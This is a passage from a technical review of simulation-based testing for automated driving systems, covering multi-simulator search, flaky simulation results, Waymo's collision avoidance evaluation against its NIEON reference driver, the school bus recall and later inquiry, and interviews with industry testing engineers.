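The researchers compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate model that replaced some of the slow runs. Each method had the same amount of time, and the researchers confirmed all the failures in the slower simulator. The table gives the average number of failures per search and, in brackets, the share of known failure groups that were found.

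| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Costly simulator only | Surrogate model | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (Autoware Mini) | 17 (23%) | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 (0%) | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Motorway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 (22%) | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

SimFusion found the most failures and covered the most groups of failures, although finding more failures also makes it easier to cover more groups. In the pedestrian scenario, its failures were spread less evenly across the groups than those found with the compute-intensive simulator alone.

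SimFusion used the slower simulator for 31.4% fewer runs than the search that used only that simulator, but it still sent about 62% of its scenarios there. Collecting training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Including this time, and assuming that six searches share it, SimFusion needed 62 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with 99 for the surrogate method.

The classifier's contribution is less clear. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. For FrenetiX, this implies that random choice found about 36 failures per search, still more than twice the 16 found with the compute-intensive simulator alone. Most of the gain over using that simulator alone therefore seems to come from mixing the two simulators, although the paper attributes it to the classifier.

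The researchers also checked for missed failures by rerunning samples of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator in the slower one. There, 20% of the sampled pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the sampled FrenetiX scenarios failed. At that rate, a pedestrian search would miss up to 34 failures while finding 247. Developers could run a similar check regularly by sending the slower simulator a random share of the scenarios on which the two simulators are predicted to agree.

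*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting only the failures that occur in two simulators. This reduces false alarms but can miss more real failures. Suppose two simulators each reproduce 70% of real failures, independently of each other. Investigating only the failures that occur in both would catch 49% of the real ones, while investigating those that occur in either would catch 91%. In practice, simulators often share simplifications, so both can produce the same false failure or miss the same real one.

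### Runs that change when repeated

Running the same scenario again in the same simulator can give a different result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 scenarios ten times each in CARLA. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. This includes changes from one collision to two, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios changed, but the driving system and the scenarios were also different.

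In repeated runs of one CARLA cut-in scenario, the other car sometimes got ahead of the tested vehicle before changing lanes and caused a severe crash. In other runs it stayed behind, and the tested vehicle recovered from a milder collision. Small differences at the start probably grew into these different outcomes. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, repeated runs had diverged by the third set of sensor readings, about a tenth of a second in.

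In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in five combinations of simulator and driving system. They measured changes between pass and fail separately from changes in the scores that determine those verdicts. For the least stable requirement in each combination, the share of tests that changed verdict ranged from 1% to 74% across the combinations.

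When a test's results vary between runs, a single run can also miss failures. In 1,000 tests of the driving system Pylot, running each test once revealed 19 cases in which Pylot came too close to another vehicle, while running each test ten times revealed 66.

Discarding unstable tests would remove many of these failures. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests and found only one that was physically impossible, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. The others showed unstable control or small differences in otherwise normal driving, and some of these could be real faults.

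### Telling a 10% failure from a one-off

Suppose a sweep produces one crash, and an engineer reruns the scenario to find out whether the crash has a 10% chance of happening in each run or was a one-off. If the chance is 10%, the probability that the crash never recurs in n repeats is 0.9ⁿ. The table compares this with the probability for a glitch that happens once in 1,000 runs. The repeats exclude the original crash because it prompted the check.

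| Repeats | Chance that a 10% failure never recurs | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 glitch recurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.0% |
| 29 | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 44 | 1.0% | 4.3% |

The engineer therefore needs 29 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure again if it occurs in 10% of runs. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten repeats as a rule of thumb, but ten would miss such a failure about a third of the time. Each unsafe pedestrian case was run four times on the track, and four repeats would miss such a failure about two thirds of the time.

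Telling a failure that occurs in 10% of repeats from one that occurs in 1% takes more repeats, because the 1% failure has a 25% chance of recurring at least once in 29. If a failure is classed as the 10% kind only when it recurs at least three times in 61 repeats, the chance of mistaking either kind for the other is below 5%.

Pylot's tests took 5.6 minutes each, so repeating the test for one crash 29 times would take 2.7 hours. That is manageable for a dozen failure patterns but not for several hundred individual crashes, which is a reason to merge duplicate crashes before repeating the tests.

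Another option is to rerun only the part of the software that made the bad decision. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 658 simulated collisions of Apollo from eight test generators and reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine. One scenario ended in a collision in only 4 of 20 runs.

Huai and colleagues then reconstructed the messages that Apollo's planner had received before each collision and fed them back into it. The planner produced the same faulty path every time, for all 658 collisions. This gives engineers a repeatable test for a planning fault, but it can't show whether the simulator sent realistic messages. It also can't show whether a new release would get into the same situation, because the recorded messages don't change in response to how the new planner drives.

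## Waymo's collision avoidance testing before driverless release

By 2017, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was turning single traffic situations into large sets of simulation runs, a method it called fuzzing (Waymo, 2017). One example was a left turn at a flashing yellow arrow in Mesa, Arizona. Engineers recreated the junction in simulation and had the software drive the turn repeatedly. They then changed the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights to check that the vehicle still found a safe gap. They could make thousands of variations of the turn by adding pedestrians, motorcycles riding between lanes or joggers zigzagging across the street.

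Before a company removes the human driver, it has to decide which scenario variations to keep and what result is good enough, which is harder than generating the variations. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes Waymo's approach. Waymo tests conflicts that another road user starts and that require urgent braking or swerving, such as a car running a red light. The test leaves out sensor failures and other vehicle faults, which Waymo examines separately. The scored runs all take place in simulation because Waymo needs a result within several weeks of choosing a candidate release.

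### Where the scenarios come from

The first source is a structured description language. It lists types of road user, where each one starts and ends, traffic lights and signs, road features and manoeuvres. Engineers go through the combinations and drop those that can't produce a conflict or lie outside the operational design domain (ODD). They also consider factors that could make a scenario harder, such as a hidden pedestrian, a steep hill or low sun.

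Records of crashes involving human drivers are the second source. National crash databases show which kinds of collision the list must include, but they contain little detail about how the cars moved beforehand. Waymo therefore adds video and sensor recordings of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes, which also provide realistic speeds and accelerations.

The third source of scenarios is Waymo's own driving. When the company prepared to go driverless in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it started with scenarios from its service in suburban Chandler, Arizona, and measured how the new streets differed. The new streets had eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. Close passes by scooter and skateboard riders moving at over 5 m/s were 17 times as frequent in the new areas. The engineers added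 scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and someone jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

To check its scenario collection, Waymo reviewed 419 conflicts from road testing in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the vehicle would otherwise have collided. The collection did not cover 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. Kusano and colleagues take the result as a sign that the collection already covered most conflicts. The share missing from the next 419 conflicts, after the additions, would be a better test of that.

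### Building a run from track data

Engineers turn each description into a logical scenario by choosing the parameters that matter. When a car pulls out of a driveway in front of the ADS, for example, it matters whether parked cars hide the driveway and whether there is an empty lane to swerve into. The number of lanes in that direction, whether three or five, makes little difference because the conflict happens in the nearest one. The engineers then pick several values for speeds, accelerations and times to collision (TTC), and make a concrete scenario from each set of values.

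In 2022 most of these scenarios began on a test track. Staff drove the manoeuvre at a safe distance, or used a dummy in place of a pedestrian, while an instrumented vehicle recorded sensor data. Engineers could then move the other road users or change their speeds in simulation to make a collision more likely. They had to simulate all the sensor data for conflicts that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those at high speed or with a light rail train.

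Both kinds of run include perception and its delays. The simulator reproduces the delays by giving each software module its 95th-percentile computing time from on-road driving. Without these delays, the simulated vehicle could react too early.

### NIEON, the driver the ADS has to match

Waymo compares the ADS with its reference driver model, NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict" (Waymo, 2022). No person drives like this all the time, since everyone looks away sometimes.

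NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

response time = intercept + slope × time the event takes to unfold

With an invented intercept of 0.4 seconds and a slope of 0.6, NIEON responds after 0.7 seconds to an event that lasts half a second, and after 1.6 seconds to one that lasts two seconds. Reducing the intercept by 0.2 seconds makes every response 0.2 seconds faster, so a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres less before the response. Waymo uses a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so the standard is stricter where an impact would do more harm.

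Waymo then simulates the model braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A person has to choose without knowing how each option would end, so in this respect NIEON is better than even an attentive human.

In another respect, the comparison is lenient, because NIEON starts with the speed and position that the ADS had when the conflict began. If an ADS approaches a row of parked vans at 50 km/h where a careful driver would have slowed to 30, NIEON also arrives at 50. Both may hit a pedestrian who steps out, in which case the ADS matches its reference. The comparison measures how well the ADS reacts but provides little evidence about whether it should have been driving so fast.

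### Scoring by group

The UN's cut-in guidance applies its driver model case by case. Waymo considers it impractical to beat NIEON in every variation, so it combines results into groups defined by the type of conflict and the other road user. One group, for vehicles cutting across at right angles, contains left turns, right turns and cars going straight. The ADS must do at least as well as NIEON in every group, across all vehicle conflicts combined, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. Good results with cut-ins therefore can't make up for poor results with cyclists, although good results in the same group can hide a bad result in one cyclist scenario.

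Waymo makes the comparison twice. The first counts collisions of any severity, leaving out those where the vehicle was stationary or was hit only from behind. The second counts collisions in which the predicted probability of a serious injury reaches a threshold:

| Other road user | Threshold for a serious injury event |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | 5% |
| Child on foot | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 10% |

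An impact with an 8% risk counts as serious between two cars but not between a car and an adult pedestrian. Both still count as collisions in the first comparison.

Neither comparison covers secondary conflicts that may follow an avoidance maneuver. An ADS that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian may be hit by the car behind, and one that swerves may drive into someone else's path. Kusano and colleagues left out these conflicts because estimating them would require predicting how other people react.

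### A z-test for the choice of scenarios

A scenario that NIEON always survives, or never survives, can't separate a better driver from a worse one. Waymo does not remove such scenarios, but sees no need for many of them. To check whether a group has enough useful ones, it changes NIEON's response time in fixed steps and runs the group at each setting. A single-proportion z-test then shows whether the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain:

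z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Here p₁ is the share of scenarios in which the standard driver collides, p₂ is the same share for a slower driver, and n is the number of scenarios. With the usual 5% criterion, a z above 1.96 counts as a real difference. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Scenarios | Collisions, standard driver | Collisions, driver 0.2 s slower | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
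| Cyclist crossing | 200 | 40 | 54 | 2.5 |
| Car leaving a driveway | 200 | 42 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Car leaving a driveway, 40 scenarios added | 240 | 54 | 69 | 2.3 |

The cyclist group passes, but the driveway group does not. Most of the driveway scenarios are too easy or impossible for both drivers, so the slower driver's extra 0.2 seconds changes only three results. With the same mix of scenarios, the group would need about 2,800 in total to reach 1.96. Adding 40 scenarios near the boundary between crashing and avoiding a crash is enough, because the slower driver collides in 24 of them and the standard driver in 12.

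The test treats the standard driver's failure rate as a fixed number, although both drivers run the same scenarios. Counting only the scenarios where their results differ would account for this. In the cyclist group, the slower driver may collide in every scenario where the standard driver does, plus 14 more, which would very rarely happen by chance.

The test uses only NIEON's results, so Waymo can't bias the selection towards scenarios that suit its own software. Kusano and colleagues argue that adding more easy scenarios would not affect the comparison because the ADS and NIEON would have the same outcome, but this holds only if the ADS passes the easy ones. The end-to-end autopilots in the CCTest study failed some tests after passing harder ones of the same type, and a set of scenarios concentrated near NIEON's limit is likely to miss faults of that kind. Waymo relies on other methods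 to find them, including hazard analysis and "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through large amounts of previously recorded traffic.

### Breadth instead of full sweeps

Waymo used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups for San Francisco and Phoenix, an average of about 370 per group, whereas a full sweep of a single traffic situation can take 100,000 runs. Kusano and colleagues estimate that varying only the appearance of objects could make the collection hundreds to thousands of times larger. They instead chose a few representative scenarios for many situations, and they test separately whether the perception system recognises different versions of the same object. Some conditions are easier to vary in every scenario. For example, Waymo repeated the entire evaluation with simulated fog because light fog was part of the new ODD.

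Adaptive searches like those of GUARD and AV-Fuzzer would test each release on different scenarios, which makes the scores hard to compare. A fixed set of scenarios keeps the scores comparable, but engineers may tune the software to it. Adding conflicts from the road, as Waymo does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The scores are not crash rates, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic. Adding scenarios to a difficult group, such as pedestrians leaving a crowd, would raise the overall share of collisions even if the vehicle did not change. The comparison with NIEON is more robust, since both are tested on the same mix of scenarios, but a different mix within a group could still change which performs better.

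### Ten repeats and 70 track tests

Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software to see how much the scores varied. The 95th percentile of the changes, as a share of the scenarios in the group, was 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious injury events. In a group of 370 scenarios, 1.5% is between five and six collisions. An ADS that has two fewer collisions than NIEON in such a group might have more than NIEON in the next repeat.

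Before each start of driverless service, Waymo also reproduces about 70 of the scenarios on a test track with the same candidate software. A specialist sits behind the wheel, but the vehicle stays in autonomous mode even if it hits something, so the targets have to be soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. These tests can't check collisions with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

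The simulator passes the check if it produces at least as many collisions as occur on the track and if, in most runs, the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment. A simulated vehicle that is ahead has usually braked less, which makes the simulation pessimistic.

Both conditions leave room for error. Five collisions in simulation and five on the track satisfy the first condition, even if they happened in ten different scenarios. In the track study with the hesitating pedestrian, Fremont and colleagues compared the results case by case, which would expose such a mismatch. A simulated vehicle that is ahead of the real one can also make the result too optimistic. If the vehicle crosses in front of a cyclist, a simulated vehicle that is half a second early may clear the path while the real one gets hit.

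### What Waymo published and what it kept back

Kusano and colleagues report that the ADS met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries. They did not publish the collision counts for the ADS or NIEON, the results of the 35 groups, the response times that set the standard, or the collision counts from the track. Without these figures, readers can judge the method but can't tell whether the ADS passed easily or by less than the variation between repeats.

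Waymo described one group in which the ADS got worse, with a pedestrian crossing in front of the vehicle. The previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new one braked harder and earlier, and had more simulated collisions. The earlier braking also changed when NIEON took over, which changed NIEON's results, and relative to NIEON the group had only one more collision than before. Waymo regarded the new behaviour as more cautious and did no further testing. That may have been right, since the score ignored how narrowly the old release had missed the pedestrian. But the judgement went against the collision count, and nobody outside Waymo can review it without the missing figures.

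Waymo reported collision counts in a related study, for which it reconstructed fatal crashes from ten years of human driving in Chandler. It simulated the ADS in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The ADS avoided a collision in 12 of the 16 simulated conflicts, and NIEON did so in 10. Kusano and colleagues argue that NIEON is a demanding standard because it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

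The difference of two conflicts is too small to show that the ADS reacts better than NIEON. Even if the ADS avoided every conflict that NIEON avoided plus two more, a result this favourable to the ADS would occur by chance one time in four if the two were equally good. The sample also contains only fatal crashes, so almost any attentive driver would improve on the original outcome.

### A newer driver model and generated scenes

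By 2026 Waymo also had a reference driver model called ReD. As with the UN's two models, changing the reference changes which collisions count as avoidable, so Waymo would have to repeat the z-test with ReD. Scores against ReD and NIEON are comparable only if both models were run on the same scenarios.

In February 2026 Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes that no Waymo vehicle has recorded, such as a tornado on the road ahead. This extends a trend that Kusano and colleagues described in 2022, when a growing share of new scenarios used simulated sensor data. They warned that a programme relying heavily on such data must also validate it. Validation is harder for generated scenes than for the older ones, because a track crew can restage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van but not a tornado,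 and the 70 track tests would not show whether the generated lidar data is right.

### The stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. US drivers must generally wait while the bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo vehicle came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop sign.

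Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The ADS already had a feature that kept it from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A new release then changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes made the ADS drive on after stopping for a school bus, because the ADS had classified itself as blocking the bus.

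| Date in 2025 | What happened, according to the filing |
|---|---|
| 20 August | date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys it broadly |
| 22 September | first known event: a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on too early |
| October | engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | a safety committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
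| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It found the problem by monitoring vehicles on the road. The filing does not describe any tests of the August release, so readers can't tell from it whether Waymo had no test for this situation, had a test that the software passed, or saw a failure and misjudged it.

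The published collision avoidance method would have been a poor way to find this fault because it covers conflicts that others start and counts collisions. If a simulated vehicle drives past a stopped bus without hitting anyone, the run has no collision, and the ADS has done as well as NIEON. To find the fault, the pass criterion would have to require the vehicle to stay where it is until the bus's lights stop flashing and its arm folds in. A useful sweep would vary the direction of approach, the traffic behind, and how long the bus waits, since the fault appeared only after the vehicle had stopped or begun to stop.

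### How Waymo tested the fix

The first vehicles received the fix six days after the committee's decision. According to the filing, this followed "successful validation", but it does not specify whether that meant simulation, track tests or both. On 3 December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to describe every test, simulation and analysis related to the behaviour, including those still planned, with the measures used and the conclusions.

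Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update made its vehicles better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district in Texas had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November. Some of these may have involved vehicles still waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations in January. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the district had counted 24 violations, the latest on 12 January.

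By then Waymo had also tested its software with the district's buses, in December. The company told a local broadcaster that it was working with the district on tests to better understand the patterns and conditions of stop-arm lights, according to School Bus Fleet. That suggests Waymo was looking at how its vehicles recognise the signals as well as at their faulty decision to move on. School officials in Austin and Atlanta preferred a remedy that needed no software test, asking Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school (Education Week, 2026).

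In the incident on 12 January, another cause, or at least a contributor, was a remote assistant's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for an oncoming school bus on a four-lane road in Austin. After three cars passed the bus, the Waymo vehicle sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove on with the bus's stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

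The November fix was meant to stop the ADS from prioritizing keeping out of the way over waiting for a bus. It does not obviously protect against a wrong answer from a remote assistant. A simulation could cover this case only if the assistant's reply were a parameter that could be "No" while the lights are flashing.

The five other cars also show why ordinary drivers are a weak benchmark for the ADS here. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. A vehicle could do better than the average driver and still illegally pass a school bus every week. The law sets a simpler standard than any driver model because it requires every vehicle to wait.

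### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, almost three quarters of those Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every vehicle, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents.

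The fix did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update, and almost 51 weeks between the update and the new inquiry. At a constant weekly rate, about 86% of the incidents would have come after the fix, or somewhat fewer allowing for school holidays. "Most", the word NHTSA used, could mean 60%, which would be a large improvement, or 95%, which would be a higher rate than before. The agency's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

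Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete measure of violations, because someone has to record the violation and the authorities have to act on it. The first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

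## What engineers at vehicle companies use and doubt

Researchers tried most of the methods described so far on open-source driving software, so it is unclear whether a vehicle company could use them. In *From Research to Practice*, Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at a large car maker about 17 research papers. They do not name the company, but two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026).

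### How 1,389 papers became 17

Four practitioners at the car maker proposed 12 questions about testing. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated them from 1 to 5. Two questions about end-to-end systems, such as the four autopilots in the CCTest study, tied for the highest average rating, 4.4. One was how this design changes the testing strategy, and the other was how a company can argue that its testing is complete. The credibility of simulations came next, at 4.2.

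With five raters, one person changing a rating by one point shifts the average by 0.2, so the order of these three questions means little. The completeness question averaged only 3.4 when it was about automated driving in general, which is a larger difference.

The researchers searched for papers on the top two questions, found 1,389 and kept 17. Sixteen present ways to generate dangerous scenarios for end-to-end systems, which is narrower than what the engineers had asked. Only one concerns completeness. They excluded papers that did not explicitly target end-to-end systems, which would rule out work such as GUARD, which was tested on a motion planner.

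They then summarised each paper's method in one sentence and presented the papers at a workshop. The engineers therefore based their verdicts on a presentation, not on trying the tools.

### What the engineers used, wanted and doubted

| Method | Engineers' view |
|---|---|
| Subset simulation | already used similar techniques |
| Generating variations of recorded scenes | matched their existing coverage-driven testing |
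| CCTest's barely avoidable conflicts | highly valuable |
| Evolutionary search that temporarily fixes the less important parameters | highly useful for their growing scenario database |
| Surrounding cars trained to create risky situations together | highly relevant to their move towards reactive traffic |
| A printed pattern on a pedestrian's shirt that misleads the software | highly relevant |
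| Changing the scene during a run until the vehicle breaks a requirement | hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Altering pixels across a video | unclear whether a real camera would record such images |
| Generating video of dangerous traffic for several cameras | promising, but hard to integrate |
| Searching for deadlocks between automated vehicles | not a current priority |

In general, the engineers preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic or limit what other road users can do.

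The engineers also relied on experience to judge what is realistic. They considered a shirt pattern designed to fool a neural network more realistic than altered pixels because they had seen the software miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

The video method uses one model to pick the most dangerous vehicle, a second to generate its path and a third to produce the images. A company would have to connect all three to its own tools, and an error in any of them could cause a false failure. The engineers also wanted a common framework for comparing methods.

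### Scenarios stored as recordings

The engineers found AutoFuzz promising but could not readily use it. AutoFuzz requires scenarios with parameters it can change, but many of the company's scenarios are logs (recordings of real drives), which engineers cannot fully search or alter.

Suppose a driving log contains a car cutting in 30 metres ahead, and an engineer wants to test the same cut-in at 20 metres. The engineer has to find the cut-in in the log, move the car, and check that its new path doesn't run through another car. If the tested software uses cameras, the engineer also needs new images that show the car in its new position.

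Replaying even an unaltered log gives misleading results once the tested vehicle leaves the recorded path. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned logs into three-dimensional scenes and ran four end-to-end systems in them, comparing replayed with reactive traffic in 656 pairs of runs. With replayed traffic, 195 runs ended in a collision that was not the tested vehicle's fault, compared with 9 with reactive traffic. The tested vehicle was at fault in 113 collisions with replayed traffic and 139 with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance. An engineer reviewing the collisions from replay would therefore have spent nearly two thirds of the time on ones that were not the tested vehicle's fault.

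### How end-to-end software changes the task

Torc's planner received the positions of other vehicles, so the researchers could test it without simulating a camera. An end-to-end system doesn't receive those positions, so the simulator has to generate what every camera and lidar would record wherever the simulated vehicle drives, including places the recording car never went.

The AETHER team measured how far from the recorded path these images remain usable. At distances of up to 3 metres to the side of the path, the UniAD system kept at least 94% of its ability to detect objects. The VAD system kept 96% at 2 metres and 88% at 3. The team marks a moment in a run as trusted if the vehicle is within such a limit and its heading differs from the recorded one by no more than 10 degrees. With reactive traffic, 64% of at-fault collisions happened at a trusted moment. Poor images may have contributed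 to the other 36%.

A lane change moves a vehicle sideways by about 3.5 metres, which exceeds both limits. The limits also account only for the loss from leaving the path. Even on the path, UniAD's detection score was 0.265 with generated images and 0.380 with real ones, so a "trusted" collision may still be caused by the simulator.

Instead of images, *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the network's internal representation of the scene, which takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. This skips the part of the network that interprets new images, so it would be a poor way to test whether the network detects a pedestrian whose clothes blend into the background.

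Varying appearance also enlarges the parameter space. Adding ten clothing colours and ten positions of the sun to a sweep of 100,000 runs increases it to 10 million.

End-to-end systems give engineers fewer internal signals to examine when a run fails, which is why ROCAS could not trace one such system's accidents to a module. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, 20 of whom worked on end-to-end systems. Thirteen of the 20 at least sometimes tested only inputs and outputs, and ten had partial access to the internals, for example through checkpoints inside the network. None used tests that require full access.

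*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) presents a method that links a network's internal signals to concepts people can understand, and reports that correlations without a causal basis often affected the network's predictions.

Retraining a whole network can change its behaviour anywhere, whereas changing one planner setting leaves a separate perception module as it was. Test results from before retraining are therefore weaker evidence about the new release. The car maker's engineers gave an average score of 3.8 to the question of how to reuse safety evidence across releases.

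### How nine companies plan tests and where they get stuck

The nine experts start from the function under test, because parking and motorway driving need different scenarios and pass criteria. They then choose a test environment that can produce the evidence they need. A software-only simulation can run many cases but can't reveal delays in the vehicle's hardware. To find those, engineers connect the real computer or the whole vehicle to the simulator. Test tracks and public roads add real sensors and surroundings. Teams move back and forth between these environments as the software changes.

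Song and colleagues sorted the experts' difficulties into four areas.

| Area | Problems | Remedies offered | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | rare situations are missing and generated ones can be unrealistic | add road recordings and AI-generated variations | knowing when the collection is sufficient |
| Fidelity | simulated sensors, materials and reflections differ from real ones; software changes when installed in the vehicle | more realistic scene reconstruction; new simulations after conversion | the remaining gap between simulation and road |
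| Running tests and observing failures | unstable systems, failures that don't recur, incomplete logs and too little time | cloud uploads and remote access to logs | reproducing rare failures |
| Deciding | no agreed meaning of "safe enough" and few comparable results | shared standards and benchmarks | acceptance criteria and safety arguments for learned software |

The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its purpose. One that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception.

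The software can also differ between simulator and vehicle. Companies compress neural networks to fit the vehicle's computer, for example by storing their numbers less precisely. A sweep on the original network then tests slightly different software from what the vehicle runs, and the results are most likely to differ near the performance boundary. Running the sweep on the compressed version would avoid this.

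One tester described critical failures that occurred only occasionally and took several teams and suppliers to investigate. None of the experts knew a general solution. Replaying recorded messages, as Huai and colleagues do, helps when the planner is a separate module, but for an end-to-end system engineers would have to save the camera and lidar data. One engineer had trouble getting even ordinary logs, which the team sometimes had to transfer by hand. Some countries also restrict sending such data abroad, so companies may need local data centres.

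The study proposes a six-stage process that starts from the safety claim a test should support and uses failures on the road to update the scenario collection. Nobody has yet evaluated the process in an industrial project.

### When to stop

None of the nine companies had a single rule for when to stop testing. The experts mentioned requirements set before a test campaign, coverage and performance thresholds, engineering experience, and running out of time or money. Certification tests set a minimum, and human crash statistics can serve as a higher standard.

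One company releases its software in phases with mileage targets and checks that the vehicle keeps behaving as expected. Driving these distances can reveal common problems but provides little evidence about crashes. After 100,000 kilometres without a crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about 48 per million miles, 25 times the rate that Feng and colleagues give for the average US driver.

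*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a more explicit rule for tests in learned simulators. Testing may stop when three things hold over a recent window of runs:

- coverage has hardly grown
- almost no new failure modes have appeared
- the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure rate is narrow.

Simulator errors must also be rare, and no required part of the scenario space may be left untested. The tester chooses all the thresholds.

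A search may stop finding new failures because of its own limits. AV-Fuzzer's last 180 hours would have met the condition on new failures, even though the tool can miss some kinds of crash. A narrow interval is not necessarily reassuring either, since a vehicle known to fail in 39% to 41% of runs would meet that condition. A team can use the rule to judge that more runs of the same kind would add little, but to decide on release it also needs a limit on the failure rate.

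### What coverage should count

The review's only paper on completeness starts from driving skills, such as changing lanes. Its method finds recorded examples of these skills, estimates how their parameters vary together and generates new combinations. The engineers considered it highly relevant, but they still did not know what to count, what target to set, how much coverage is achievable or how coverage relates to safety.

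*Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists scenarios, situations and requirements as things a team can count. Measured coverage can vary widely depending on what the team counts. For example, with five parameters of ten values each, 1,000 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values (100% pairwise coverage) but at most 1% of the 100,000 full combinations.

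A target of 100% coverage may be unreachable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that even endless data collection may not achieve it if the collection strategy is inadequate. For example, a fleet that drives only by day will never record a night scene.

The paper also describes converting scenarios into an equivalent mileage. If each of 100,000 scenarios stands for 500 metres of driving, they represent 50,000 kilometres, but only 25,000 if half of them repeat conditions already covered. Mileage is a familiar unit for engineers, but the result depends on how they judge which scenarios are repeats.

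Linking coverage to safety is the hardest part, because a test can cover a situation that the vehicle handles badly. GUARD's map, for example, had high coverage but still missed many failures. A simple count also gives a harmless situation the same weight as a deadly one. Weighting situations by frequency and severity would bring coverage closer to a risk estimate, but would require reliable figures for rare events.

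### What has changed since 2021

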